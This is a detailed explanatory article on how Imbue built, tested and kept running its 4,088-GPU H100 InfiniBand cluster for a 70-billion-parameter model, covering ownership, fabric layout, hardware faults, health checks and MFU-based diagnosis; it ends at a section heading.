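# Imbue's 4,088-GPU H100 training cluster: how it was built, tested and kept running

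## The company, the cluster and its networks

Imbue is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. In the first half of 2024 it trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) on a cluster of 4,088 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A GPU is the processor that does the arithmetic of training, and a training cluster is hundreds of servers full of GPUs, wired together so that they can work on one problem at once. The main record of the project is Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, which the company published on 25 June 2024. It describes getting servers to boot, getting them to exchange data at full speed, finding the broken ones, and restarting the training run when something fails. Jonathan Frankle, the chief AI scientist of Databricks, had faced the same problems with other clusters. He said in Latent Space's *State of the Art*,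 a podcast episode released the same day, that he had never seen a comprehensive public discussion of this work.

Kanjun Qiu, the chief executive, and Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer, founded Imbue in 2021 as Generally Intelligent, according to AI Engineer's *Beyond the Prototype*. At first they worked on agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. Qiu explained in Latent Space's *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)* that those agents learned to climb and to open complicated doors but never learned to plan, so the company turned to large language models trained for reasoning. Training such models takes a great deal of hardware. In September 2023 the company renamed itself Imbue and announced $200 million of new funding at a valuation above $1 billion. Konrad and Cai reported in Forbes that it had about 20 employees and "access to" 10,000 H100s, which the founders said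 was roughly the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

### What Imbue released, and what it did next

The infrastructure post was one part of a larger release. The overview, *Training a 70B model from scratch*, describes a model that about a dozen engineers and researchers trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, less than a seventh of what Meta used for its Llama 3 model of the same size. After further training on multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. The comparison somewhat favors Imbue's model, because GPT-4o had no such tuning and Imbue had both models answer without first writing out their reasoning.

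Imbue kept the weights. What it gave away was the material around the model:

- The infrastructure post came with scripts. The current copy of the post has lost its list of them, but downes.ca has a copy from April 2025 with all six items: health checks for single machines, a patch that improves error logging in NVIDIA's communication library, a stress test for GPUs, networking tests, a parser for the network's event log, and a generator of heavy test traffic.
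- The evaluation data consisted of cleaned-up subsets of 11 public benchmarks and a new set of questions about understanding code. Albrecht also mentioned about 450,000 human judgments of how clear and how good the questions were.
- CARBS is a tool for tuning hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that engineers choose before training starts. Imbue trained thousands of small models with it, worked out how the best settings change with size, and so got the 70-billion-parameter run right on the first attempt.

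Albrecht made this choice because plenty of weights were already public, while hardly anybody discussed the rest. The scripts need some adapting. Albrecht said much of Imbue's tooling was specific to this cluster and that other teams would still have to build their own systems for managing machines and collecting logs.

Imbue has since moved away from training large models, at least in public. Its index of posts has no announcement of another foundation model between June 2024 and May 2026, and mostly lists tools for people who write software with AI agents. The first was Sculptor, an interface for running several coding agents in parallel. Imbue shipped it in October 2025 after a sprint that left the company's leaders disillusioned. In *A more radical Imbue* (2026), one of them described the remedy as letting small teams build many open projects of their own choosing. The results include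 mngr, for running agents in large numbers, and Vet, for catching their mistakes. Catalyst, released in July 2026, is the closest to the old work. *Automating AI model research with evolution* (2026) introduced it as a research tool that maintains a population of competing interpretations of the same experiments. Imbue tested it by having it improve the training script of a toy language model. Each experiment took five minutes on a single H100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research.

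### Whose machines they were

Imbue wrote in 2024 that it had trained the model "on our own infrastructure". Whether it owned that infrastructure is surprisingly hard to establish.

The case that Imbue owned the cluster starts with Dell Technologies' press release of 28 November 2023, *Imbue to Develop Next-Generation AI Models*. Dell announced a $150 million agreement with Imbue to build a computing cluster with "nearly 10,000" H100s. Dell said the design included smaller clusters for quick experiments, which Imbue could network into a large one for big training runs. The trade press took this as a purchase, as in The Stack's headline, *AI startup Imbue spends $150m on Dell servers*. But Dell also mentioned, near the end of the release, that a company named Voltage Park managed the system.

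Voltage Park was a new cloud firm that rented out GPUs. At its launch, a month before Dell's announcement, it said it had around 24,000 H100s and that its clusters were already serving Imbue, among other companies. According to Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI*, the firm had bought $500 million worth of GPUs and was wholly owned by a nonprofit, the Navigation Fund. Blocks and Files (2025) described the $500 million as a grant from the fund. The cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb founded the Navigation Fund, and his other nonprofit, the Astera Institute, led Imbue's $200 million funding round, as Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Astera Institute on Investment in Imbue* (2023) confirms. The same donor therefore backed both Imbue and its supplier, which may be why neither was very careful to distinguish between the two companies in public.

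Albrecht's own account suggests that Imbue leased the cluster. He told the podcast that Imbue had worked closely with Voltage Park "to set up all their clusters", including deciding what to order, and that the hardware also had to suit "their other customers". According to Best of AI's *Voltage Park to deploy $500M worth of Nvidia H100s* (2023), a summary of an article in The Register, Voltage Park was already leasing GPUs to Imbue in October 2023. Another summary of the Register's reporting, at daily.dev, mentions year-long leases of up to 4,088 H100s, exactly the size of the cluster Imbue later wrote about. By 2025 Voltage Park was advertising InfiniBand clusters of up to 8,176 GPUs, twice 4,088, so 4,088 looks like the company's standard unit.

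It is unclear whether the $150 million bought hardware, rented it, or paid for some mixture of hardware, service and financing. Spread over 10,000 GPUs, it comes to $15,000 each, servers included, which looks low for a purchase, since Voltage Park's $500 million for 24,000 comes to nearly $21,000 each. As rent, it would pay for 10,000 GPUs for about eleven months at $1.89 an hour, the lowest rate that daily.dev quotes. It is also unclear whether Dell's "nearly 10,000" GPUs were part of Voltage Park's 24,000 or additional to them. The most likely reading is that Voltage Park owned the 4,088-GPU cluster and Imbue used it, with "our own" meaning control more than ownership. Ownership has since become harder to trace because Voltage Park has merged with Lightning AI, a cloud platform for building AI applications. Latham & Watkins (2026) announced the completed merger in January 2026. The combined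 company is called Lightning AI and is valued at more than $2.5 billion.

Control over the hardware was what mattered for the engineering. Imbue's engineers could log into the lowest-level controls of every server and call Dell or NVIDIA directly about a fault. When a machine fails at an ordinary cloud provider, the customer restarts the job and hopes for a better machine. Albrecht thought Imbue's direct access saved a lot of time. Frankle, whose company rented from cloud providers, said it still ended up discussing cables, firmware and even power contracts with them.

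### 4,088, 4,092 or 4,096

Sources give three different GPU counts for this cluster. Imbue's post says 4,088, which is 511 machines with eight GPUs each, and the copy from April 2025 has the same figure. The podcast host, reading from the post on the day it came out, said 4,092, which cannot be right because it would take 511 and a half machines. Either the host misspoke or the first version of the post had an error that Imbue later corrected. In the same conversation, Albrecht gave the round number 4,096, which would be 512 machines.

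The missing machine gave up its place to the network's management software. The GPUs exchange data over InfiniBand, a high-speed network, and all the InfiniBand switches and cables together form what engineers call the fabric. NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) configures and monitors the whole fabric from one place. The servers that run UFM have to plug into the fabric themselves, and Imbue reserved some connections for them. A machine with GPUs takes eight connections, so a fabric with room for 4,096 has room for 511 such machines and UFM, but not for 512. (The figure of 10,000 H100s in the podcast's title is something else again, and presumably refers to all of Imbue's clusters together.)

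### Why one bad part is everyone's problem

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, too much for one of Voltage Park's H100s, which had 80 gigabytes of memory each. Imbue therefore used Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the model. In each training step, the GPUs go through the model layer by layer, sending one another their slices so that each briefly has the whole layer and can apply it to its own batch of text. They then work back through the layers to calculate how the weights should change, add up the changes calculated by all the GPUs, and update their slices. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective communication among GPUs, carries out these exchanges.

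The training is synchronous, so no GPU can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest GPU. If 4,087 GPUs need one second each and the last one needs two, the step takes two seconds and the whole cluster runs at half speed. If the last one fails, the others wait until a timer runs out, and the run crashes.

Scale makes this much worse, because delays that are rare on one GPU become common across thousands. If each GPU independently stalls briefly in one step out of a thousand, a single machine of eight would complete more than 99% of steps without a delay. With 4,088 GPUs, the chance of a step without a delay would be 0.999 to the power of 4,088, or under 2%.

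Frankle described a real case in which a GPU slowed down a whole job without crashing or giving wrong answers. The hardware could correct the GPU's memory fault by itself, but the correction took long enough to make that GPU a straggler. Albrecht's favourite example was a worse fault, in a GPU that added numbers incorrectly without reporting an error. Imbue warned that a single flaky network connection among "over 12,000" could also slow the entire run, so its engineers wanted every component to work nearly perfectly before they trained anything.

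### Three networks

The machines were Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers. Inside each one, NVLink connected the eight GPUs directly to each other, and PCIe, the server's general internal wiring, connected them to the network cards and the main processors. Each GPU had its own network card, an NVIDIA ConnectX-7 that could send and receive at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) at the same time. The eight cards gave each machine a total of 3,200 Gbps, which Voltage Park advertised as "3.2T InfiniBand".

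Those cards belonged to the InfiniBand fabric, the first of three separate networks, which carried the training traffic. The second was an ordinary Ethernet network with 100 Gbps cards. It carried datasets and container images in and checkpoints out. Checkpoints are saved copies of a training run from which engineers can restart it. The third, also Ethernet, was only for management. It connected to a small independent processor in each server, which let Imbue change basic settings, check the power supplies or watch the boot screen even when the server's operating system had failed or was not yet installed. Without this network, Imbue would have had to do this work in person at each of the 511 machines, with a USB drive, a keyboard and a monitor.

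Imbue's first reason for paying for a second network, rather than training over Ethernet, was speed. On its machines, data leaving by Ethernet had to go from the GPU to the main processor and then out through a card. On the InfiniBand side, GPUDirect RDMA let each GPU exchange data directly with its own card, skipping the main processor. The InfiniBand cards also had more combined bandwidth. At full line rate, a copy of the 140 gigabytes of weights takes about 11 seconds to enter a machine through one 100 Gbps Ethernet card, and about a third of a second through the eight InfiniBand cards together. Because FSDP has the GPUs collect the layers again in every step, a gap that large would outweigh everything else.

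Part of the gap, however, comes from what Imbue and Voltage Park chose to buy, not from Ethernet itself. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) lets network cards read and write memory directly over Ethernet too, and Imbue acknowledged that it could have trained that way. It objected that RoCE would have required a lot of extra work on both hardware and software and is generally less reliable. Imbue gave no measurements to support the claim about reliability, and only cited another team's paper on how laborious the process is. For a group of three to six infrastructure engineers, the extra work may have been reason enough to avoid RoCE. InfiniBand also has central management, so they could manage all 320 switches through UFM instead of one at a time.

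### Why 4,096 connections take 320 switches

Imbue described its fabric as "fully non-blocking", meaning that all the GPUs can transmit at the maximum rate at once, whichever GPUs they are sending to. With 4,088 GPUs at 400 Gbps each, that is about 1.6 million gigabits per second in total. Imbue added the qualifier "in theory". In practice, reaching the full rate depends on every link being up and on the traffic spreading evenly over them. Imbue gave the number of tiers and the total number of switches but not the detailed layout, so the layout described below is a reconstruction.

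If each switch has 64 ports, a switch in the bottom tier uses 32 to connect to GPUs and 32 to connect to the next tier. The split must be even because 32 GPUs sending at full rate need 32 equally fast links to carry their data onward. In a two-tier network, each upper switch uses all 64 ports to connect downwards, so it can reach at most 64 bottom switches. With 32 GPUs on each, the network can hold at most 2,048 GPUs. A cluster with 4,096 connections is twice that size, so it needs a third tier.

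The numbers for three tiers then follow. The bottom tier needs 4,096 / 32 = 128 switches. The middle tier also splits its ports evenly between down and up, so it needs another 128. The top tier has nothing above it and can point all its ports down, which takes 4,096 / 64 = 64 switches. The sum is 320, Imbue's figure. As for cables, 4,096 of them run from the GPUs and the UFM servers to the bottom tier, 4,096 from bottom to middle and 4,096 from middle to top, 12,288 altogether. Imbue wrote "over 12,000" connections, and Albrecht spoke of 12,000 cables, each with two ends that somebody had to plug in correctly. (In another passage Imbue put the fabric at 10,000 links, which seems to be a looser rounding.)

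The match on cables is better evidence than the match on switches. Imbue did not publish the number of ports per switch, and 64 is the number that gives 320 switches. A three-tier network of this kind needs five switch ports per connection, and 5 × 4,096 / 320 = 64. The switch count therefore matches partly because the port count was chosen to fit it. The cable count is an independent check because it comes to three per connection whatever switches are used. It fits a three-tier network with full capacity at every level, as Imbue described.

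Albrecht called this cluster "a little bit non-standard" and said the usual large cluster had 127 machines on two tiers. That is one machine short of 128, just as this cluster's 511 is one short of 512, presumably for the same reason.

| | Usual cluster | Imbue's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with GPUs | 127 | 511 |
| GPUs | 1,016 | 4,088 |
| Tiers of switches | 2 | 3 |
| Connections for GPUs and UFM | 1,024 | 4,096 |
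| Switches (reconstructed) | 32 + 16 = 48 | 128 + 128 + 64 = 320 |
| Cables (reconstructed) | 2,048 | 12,288 |

Four times as many GPUs required six times as many cables and nearly seven times as many switches. Data between distant machines also had to cross more cables and switches, any of which could hold up the run. Albrecht said Imbue chose this size knowing its own workloads, and that networking becomes much more complicated and expensive at larger scales. Even at this size, the third tier caused trouble from the start because the original wiring plan for the top switches was wrong and produced eight separate networks instead of one.

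## From bare servers to a working cluster

The wiring mistake became apparent only when Imbue switched on the InfiniBand fabric. Before that, its engineers had to start up 511 servers that had no operating system, and many of them had faults.

### Installing the machines

Imbue's engineers first installed Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux, on one server by hand. They connected over the management network to the server's iDRAC, Dell's name for the small independent processor in each server. iDRAC let the server start from a disk image on an engineer's own computer and showed the server's screen in a browser. Imbue meant this to be the only manual installation, because the first server could then install Ubuntu on all the others.

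For that job Imbue chose Metal-as-a-Service (MAAS), Ubuntu's software for setting up servers in bulk. The engineers used iDRAC to make all the other machines start from the network instead of from their own drives. When a machine requested a network address as it started, MAAS sent it an address and a minimal copy of Linux, which ran in memory and installed the permanent operating system.

MAAS did not work reliably with iDRAC, so Imbue's engineers could not just wait for it to install the machines. They first had to collect the hardware address of every machine's network card themselves. During the first few installations, the clocks were so far off that security certificates looked invalid, and the machines could not install any software. MAAS also set the clocks, relayed the downloads, translated machine names into addresses and kept the inventory, so it was hard to tell which of its jobs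 had gone wrong.

About 10% of the machines, roughly 50, failed to boot, which Imbue called typical for a large GPU cluster. Most of the causes were physical: Ethernet cables that were loose or in the wrong socket, faults in iDRAC, broken power supplies, bad drives, missing internal wires, and network cards or GPUs that did not show up. Imbue wrote automatic checks for these faults, passed some machines back to Dell for testing, and filed repair tickets with the data center's staff. Meanwhile, it used the healthy machines. Albrecht told Latent Space that parts come loose in shipping even when a machine worked in the factory. He added that some of these machines and GPUs were among the first ever made, so 10% may be high for a more mature product.

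The working machines then got GPU drivers, monitoring tools and Docker, which packages a program with the software it depends on. Imbue pooled each machine's data drives so that one could fail without any data being lost. The pool compressed files automatically, which often let it hold about ten times as much plain text and repetitive log data. Installing software on 400 machines at once ran into bandwidth limits. (The rest of the 511 were presumably not ready yet.) The first heat alerts also appeared at this stage, and updating the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, fixed most of them.

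### Loose GPUs and loose cables

Basic diagnostics usually exposed a bad GPU within a couple of hours. Imbue then ran real training work on each machine separately, and many could not do it.

Reseating the GPUs fixed most of the GPU errors. A technician had to slide the 200-pound server out of its rack, remove all the cables between the cover and the GPUs, take the GPUs out, put them back in, reconnect everything and return the server to the rack.

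This repair probably caused some cases of the next fault. Server logs showed that some PCIe connections to GPUs and network cards were running on 4 lanes instead of 16, a quarter of their normal speed. On the generation of PCIe that H100s use, four lanes carry about 126 Gbps, less than a third of what one of the InfiniBand cards can send. Imbue updated the firmware of the PCIe switches and then found that the internal PCIe cables needed reseating in around a quarter of the machines, nearly 130. Imbue presumed this was because the rather fragile cables ran between the casing and the GPUs, where anyone working on the GPUs was liable to jostle or unplug them.

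Fewer than ten machines each had one of several stranger faults, which Dell helped to fix with firmware:

- Some drives looked healthy but froze the whole machine as soon as a program touched them.
- Drives appeared to Linux in random order, so MAAS put the operating system on the wrong one.
- Wrong temperature readings kept the fans at full speed. A bad NVIDIA driver was partly to blame, and Imbue went back to the previous version.
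- The main processors got stuck at 2 GHz on the cores that were doing the work.
- GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between GPU and network card, could not be turned on at all.

### Eight networks instead of one

With the machines running, Imbue installed UFM. The engineers planned to map which switch connected to which machines, check the map against the wiring diagram, and rename every switch after its physical location. But UFM could not find all 320 switches or all the machines. The data center's staff confirmed that the switches had power and that their cables were plugged in. The wiring list was wrong. It connected the top tier of switches in a way that split the fabric into eight unconnected networks. If the eight were equal in size, UFM could have reached only 40 switches from any one of them.

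Imbue did not explain why there were eight networks, but the cause may lie in how the switches were meant to be connected. In the "rail-optimized" layout that NVIDIA's *Setting the InfiniBand Cluster Topology* recommends for AI, each of a machine's network cards plugs into a different bottom switch. The first GPUs of 32 machines share one switch, the second GPUs share another, and so on up to the eighth (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*). This creates eight parallel sets of switches, which the upper tiers have to join. A plan that linked each set only to itself, all the way to the top, would produce eight separate networks.

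After the rewiring, Imbue added checks that every physical connection matched the new design. NVIDIA now has a tool for this that queries the switches over their management connections, so it works before the fabric does. NVIDIA's *Cable validation* lists the faults it can find, such as a missing cable or one in the wrong port. But it compares the cables with the plan, and Imbue's original plan was wrong, so the tool could have passed every cable.

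### Heat and flapping

UFM could now detect all the switches, and almost every port reported too high a temperature, sometimes above 70 degrees Celsius, although no data was flowing yet. Hot air was flowing back through gaps between the switches to the front of the racks, where the switches drew it in again. The usual remedy is to close such gaps with blank panels, but Imbue mentioned only "a suitable workaround" that the data center's staff helped to develop.

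The next faults appeared only when the ports were carrying data. Many ports had high error rates or were flapping, meaning that their links repeatedly switched between working and failing. Imbue's heading for this stage is "Eighteen hundred alerts". Staff cleaned and reseated the ports. Where that did not help, Imbue disabled the transceivers, the plug-in parts that convert electrical signals to light and back, and waited for replacements. Patel and Nishball wrote that transceivers fail often, mostly because of their lasers, and that an overheating transceiver probably means a flapping link. Imbue's heat problem may well have contributed to the flapping, though Imbue did not draw that connection.

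InfiniBand's adaptive routing helps protect against bad links. According to NVIDIA's *Adaptive Routing* (2024), the central management software gives each switch a group of ports on the shortest routes to a destination, and the switch chooses among them based on how busy they are. A bottom switch can send traffic up by many routes, but fewer are available on the way down, and there is no alternative to the last cable, which connects the bottom switch to the GPU's own network card.

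Imbue found that adaptive routing could no longer work around faults once about 10% of the fabric had problems. Data that goes up to the top tier and back down crosses six cables, so if each cable had a 10% chance of being bad, only about 53% (0.9^6) of those routes would be clean. This is a rough estimate, because real faults come in clusters, but it helps explain the limit. Flapping links are worse than dead ones, because a link can look fine when the switch chooses it and drop a moment later, and the set of good routes keeps changing.

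*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes similar trouble at Meta, where engineers lost 50 to 75% of the bandwidth while bringing up a research cluster. Their switches could already route around dead links, but the threshold for declaring a link dead was too conservative, so bad links stayed in use and the hardware had to keep resending data. In a later test, the engineers introduced errors into the fabric and had 512 GPUs exchange data. Bandwidth stayed much higher with adaptive routing than without it. Adaptive routing therefore does help with bad links, but Imbue had more of them than the feature could handle.

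Imbue trained anyway, on 100 to 200 machines at a time, using a method it admitted was largely improvised. The engineers sometimes launched a job on a random set of machines, watched how it performed, and tried to keep running on as many of those machines as possible. They gradually found a reliable part of the fabric this way. But each new set of machines also used a different set of InfiniBand links by default, so a machine that had performed well in one group could appear to perform badly in the next, even if the machine itself was fine.

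### Loading every link at once

To stop guessing, Imbue needed to load the entire fabric at once. The obvious test was a very large all-reduce, a common training operation in which every GPU contributes an array of numbers and receives the sum of all the arrays. But NCCL, the library that carries it out, is designed to avoid unnecessary network traffic. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the library prioritizes NVLink between GPUs in the same machine. It arranges the GPUs in a ring, where each sends only to the next, or in trees, where each exchanges data only with its parent and children.

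A test that passes data around a ring of machines could easily miss a weak cable near the top of a rail-optimized fabric. Suppose each bottom switch connects 32 machines and the ring visits all 32 before moving on. Then 31 of every 32 transfers between machines go through that one switch and never reach the upper tiers, which contain two thirds of the cables. NCCL can spread the work over all eight of a machine's network cards, so the bottom cables may carry heavy traffic while most of the others carry little.

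Imbue instead wrote a workload that pushed as much data as possible through every port simultaneously. The company has released the script, which its *Training Infrastructure Scripts* describes as "aiming to exercise every available link". UFM began to send alerts that traffic through most ports was above 97% of theoretical capacity, and some switches temporarily crashed. Imbue accepted every port still working at the end of the day and disabled the rest or set them aside for repair.

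NVIDIA's *Performance Testing* says a new cluster's worst result should be at least 95% of the maximum bandwidth. Imbue's 97% is higher but applies to "most ports", so it does not show that the whole fabric would have met NVIDIA's standard that day. The test was mainly useful for making weak ports fail before a training run depended on them.

### Letting the GPUs reach the network directly

Imbue then turned on GPUDirect RDMA, in two steps.

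Imbue first loaded an extra module into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* calls the module nvidia-peermem. It comes with NVIDIA's drivers but does not load by default, so a person or script has to load it each time the machine starts. Newer Linux kernels can do the same job without it.

The other step was to turn off PCIe Access Control Services (ACS), a feature that isolates devices inside a machine from one another. With ACS on, data that a GPU sends to the network card beside it can pass through the main processor, which GPUDirect RDMA is meant to avoid. NVIDIA warns that this can slow traffic severely or make it hang, and Imbue saw immediate hangs. On some hardware, ACS turns back on after every restart.

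Patel and Nishball put the speed of each GPU's 400 Gbps connection at only 80 Gbps without GPUDirect RDMA and NVIDIA's HPC-X communication software. With both, it should reach 391 Gbps. In Imbue's account, the burn-in came before this step, so the 97% test presumably sent data from the machines' main memory rather than from the GPUs.

### Golden machines and sudden regressions

By now the cluster worked, but machines kept breaking. Imbue cited a rule of thumb that about 3% break every week, and added that a few break repeatedly, in different ways, until somebody properly repairs them. Imbue therefore stopped picking machines at random for its large run and built up a "golden" set that it knew to be reliable. The single large fabric made this easier, because there were many machines to choose from and any of them could work with any other.

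Meta's experience supports the idea. Its engineers looked for "lemon nodes", machines that kept causing job failures although they passed the ordinary health checks. Using records such as GPU error counts, repair tickets and how often a machine had dropped out of service, they found 40 in two clusters. The 24 in the larger cluster were only 1.2% of its machines. According to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, finding these machines reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. Other improvements may have contributed, but the effect is large for so few machines. Researchers using the clusters had been avoiding machines they distrusted, but their choices correlated little with actual failures, which is a reason to doubt how well Imbue's early improvised selection worked.

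The fabric also needed constant attention. Most of the work was routine: answering UFM alerts, replacing cables and transceivers, and occasionally tracking down a faulty switch. But UFM managed the network centrally, so a fault in it could slow the whole cluster. When performance dropped across a large part of the cluster, the cause was usually either a firmware upgrade, especially one that had reached only half of the cluster, or a restart of many GPU machines at the same time. The upgrade could corrupt UFM's record of the network, and the restart flooded UFM with updates. In both cases Imbue had to restart UFM.

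### Who did the work

Albrecht said Imbue's infrastructure team had three to six people, depending on the week and on "how many things are on fire". About a dozen people worked on the whole model. When the podcast's host asked how long such a job should take, Albrecht said he could not speak to what was typical and gave no timeline.

The team of three to six people was impressively small, but it had help from other companies, so its size understates the labor that a cluster like this requires. The cluster had some 24,000 cable ends to plug in, and a slightly loose one could be as bad as a missing one. Staff from Dell, NVIDIA and the data center company H5 did much of the cabling and most of the disassembly and reassembly. Albrecht did not know how many people Dell had sent. Imbue also thanked five people at Voltage Park by name for their support throughout the project.

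### Control the hardware or rent it?

Albrecht argued for direct control because the faults would occur either way, and a cloud customer's request has to go through the provider and the data center before it reaches the supplier. Imbue also kept its own software simple, mostly Bash and Python scripts, so there were fewer layers to search when something broke. It did not use Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many machines, because Albrecht considered it a tool for services that run indefinitely, whereas an experiment runs to completion on machines that may become unavailable partway through.

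Frankle did almost the opposite at Databricks. His company was training on "like six or seven different clouds", each set up slightly differently, and the small differences added up, so it standardized whatever it could. It used an off-the-shelf version of FSDP and relied heavily on Kubernetes, which gave it the same interface everywhere. Frankle admired what Imbue had done, but thought there was too much for one company to handle, from physical security to electric power, and that "you have to abstract somewhere". Thieves had twice stolen his company's InfiniBand cables before they reached the data center, and a cloud provider at least has staff who can wait for deliveries.

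Frankle also asked how much of Imbue's work would carry over to another data center with another maker's servers. Albrecht thought most of it would, and that a second cluster would take much less time to set up. But he expected the next one to be ten times as big, with a different chip, "and then who knows". Knowledge of one server model's loose cables is less useful to a company that moves between clouds, as Databricks did.

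Cloud providers now do some of the testing that Imbue did for itself. According to AWS's *Deep health checks*, Amazon's HyperPod service tests the hardware and the connections between machines when a customer creates a cluster and whenever the customer asks. Crusoe, which rents out GPUs, says it runs burn-in tests on machines, GPUs and the network fabric before handing them over, and repeats selected tests after upgrades. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how many faults the tests miss. Still, Albrecht's complaint that cloud customers have "no way to know" what is wrong is weaker than it was in 2024.

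The complaint was fair at the time. That October, Patel and Nishball wrote that the vast majority of the new GPU clouds could not meet basic requirements such as working GPUs and networks, properly installed drivers and shared storage. Imbue was also using very early hardware from a new supplier, in a larger and less standard layout than usual. Somebody had to find the miswired top tier and the jostled cables, and a customer with no access below the operating system would have seen only a slow or broken cluster. The case for direct control is much weaker for a standard cluster that other customers have been using for a year.

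## Health checks, diagnosis and automatic restart

Even after the burn-in, some machines were unfit for training on any given day, and it was hard to tell which. Imbue's engineers wrote health checks, which are automatic tests of whether a machine is fit to join a training run, and combined them into a single command that returns yes or no. Imbue acknowledged that many of the checks were specific to its own software or covered problems that were trivial to fix. It included them because a full disk can end a run, just as a broken GPU can.

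### What the checks look for

The quick checks cover these parts of a machine:

- GPUs: all eight must be present, with up-to-date firmware. Their error-correcting memory, which repairs small errors and reports larger ones, must be switched on and free of errors.
- NVLink: the connections between the GPUs must be up and free of errors. Imbue never saw NVLink errors make a run fail, but thought they might slow one down.
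- PCIe: each connection among the GPUs, PCIe switches and network cards must have its full speed and width. This catches the jostled cables that left some connections with 4 lanes instead of 16.
- InfiniBand: error rates must not have risen, and the network driver and the firmware of cards and transceivers must be the right versions. GPUDirect RDMA must be on.
- Disks: no more than 95% of the space may be in use. The check also touches the data drives to make sure that they don't freeze the machine, as some had during installation.
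- Containers: Docker must be able to start a container that can use the GPUs, and the monitoring containers must be running.
- iDRAC: Dell's management processor must not have recorded any fatal errors.
- System log: there must be no hardware Xid errors, the numbered fault reports that NVIDIA's driver writes there, and no SXid errors, the equivalent for the switches that connect GPUs inside a machine.

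Not every Xid number indicates broken hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs*, Xid 79 means a GPU has disappeared from the PCIe connection, and Google sends the machine for repair. Xid 13 and Xid 31 usually mean the user's program tried to access memory it shouldn't have.

Imbue's log check covered more than Xid errors. Albrecht told Latent Space that machines sometimes failed to start up cleanly, or came back from a restart with new problems. Imbue therefore compiled a list of every log line it had seen and considered normal. The check compared a machine's log with this list and flagged any line that was new or out of order, so that an engineer could decide whether it mattered. This method can reveal faults that nobody has thought to look for, but the list must be kept up to date, since a driver update that rewords a harmless message would presumably set off the check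 on every machine.

Meta's *check-syslogs* takes the opposite approach and searches the log for known signs of trouble, such as Xid errors, flapping links and drive errors. This should raise fewer false alarms, but it can't find a fault that no one has written a pattern for. Imbue had good reason to expect unfamiliar faults because it had some of the first H100 machines.

### Slow tests and what Imbue released

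Some faults appear only under load or after hours, so Imbue also had slower tests. One ran large matrix calculations and measured GPU speed, memory and NVLink bandwidth. Another sent data from the GPUs through the InfiniBand cards for about 15 minutes, long enough to catch a link that flaps only occasionally.

The slowest test started NCCL, the library GPUs use to exchange data, on several machines and checked whether it stalled at random. This could take 12 to 24 hours to expose a problem, so Imbue mostly used it on new machines and ones it suspected were faulty. Imbue also watched for GPUs lowering their clock speed. Training on many machines was the best way to trigger this, because training loads the GPUs, network cards, processors and disks at once.

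Imbue released most of the checks but withheld the PCIe script, which Dell had written and Imbue could not share, and the iDRAC check, which was specific to Dell machines. Imbue's description of the scripts, in a copy that the company Lepton AI keeps on GitHub, also mentions automated fixes for common problems. It lists five folders, none of them for the systems that relaunched runs or distributed files. Another team would get a good set of tests from the release but would still have to build the systems to act on the results.

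### Reading a slow run

A run can be slow even when every machine passes. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the GPUs' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into training the model. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals.) Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the weights should change. This gives:

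MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of one GPU)

Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion operations per token. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 4,088 of them peak at about 4.04 × 10^18 operations per second. If the cluster processed 3.85 million tokens per second, it would perform 1.62 × 10^18 useful operations per second, a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40%. At that rate, training on two trillion tokens would take six days.

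Imbue did not publish its MFU, and all its percentages are relative to the MFU it expected. The podcast's host dropped that qualifier and took a starting MFU of 60 to 80% as a sign of trouble, although an absolute MFU that high would be excellent. If Imbue expected an MFU of 40%, a figure used here only as an illustration, 60 to 80% of that would be 24 to 32%.

Imbue plotted MFU for every step because the shape of the curve often indicated the type of fault. Averaging over many steps obscures that shape. If one step takes ten times as long as usual, its MFU falls to a tenth of its normal value, but the average speed over 100 steps falls by only about 8%.

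| MFU compared with expected | Likely cause, according to Imbue |
|---|---|
| Under a tenth from the start, stable | Dead switch in the second or third tier, or a PCIe connection with too few lanes |
| 30% from the start, stable | GPUDirect RDMA set up wrongly, possibly on just one machine |
| 60 to 80% from the start, stable | Bad InfiniBand links or a bad network card, or a slowed main processor |
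| Tenfold dips in single steps, at regular intervals | Saving checkpoints or running evaluations |
| Tenfold dips in single steps, at random, roughly every 15 minutes | Another program using a machine's main processor, or occasional network trouble such as slow data loading |
| Slow sag that a restart cures | Python's garbage collection |
| Good start, then dips to 70% every 15 seconds | GPUs slowing down because of heat or power problems |
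| Constant noise between 90 and 100% | Moderately bad or flapping links higher up in the fabric |

The 60 to 80% pattern can come from one faulty network card. NCCL works around the card by sending its GPU's data over NVLink to a neighboring GPU and out through that GPU's card, so two GPUs share one connection. If the GPUs normally spent a quarter of each step waiting for the network, and sharing doubled the wait, each step would take 25% longer. Every other GPU would have to wait for these two, so MFU for the whole run would fall to 80% of normal.

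Some machines with a particular type of power supply had voltage problems only when all their components ran at full load, which typically happened only in real training. These machines could pass the quick checks and then slow down the run. Checkpoints caused regular, harmless dips in MFU, which set off false alarms in any system that simply watched for low MFU.

The table narrows down the type of fault but often doesn't show which machine caused it. Imbue found InfiniBand problems especially hard to trace because the routes through the fabric depended on which machines were in the run.

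### The slow sag

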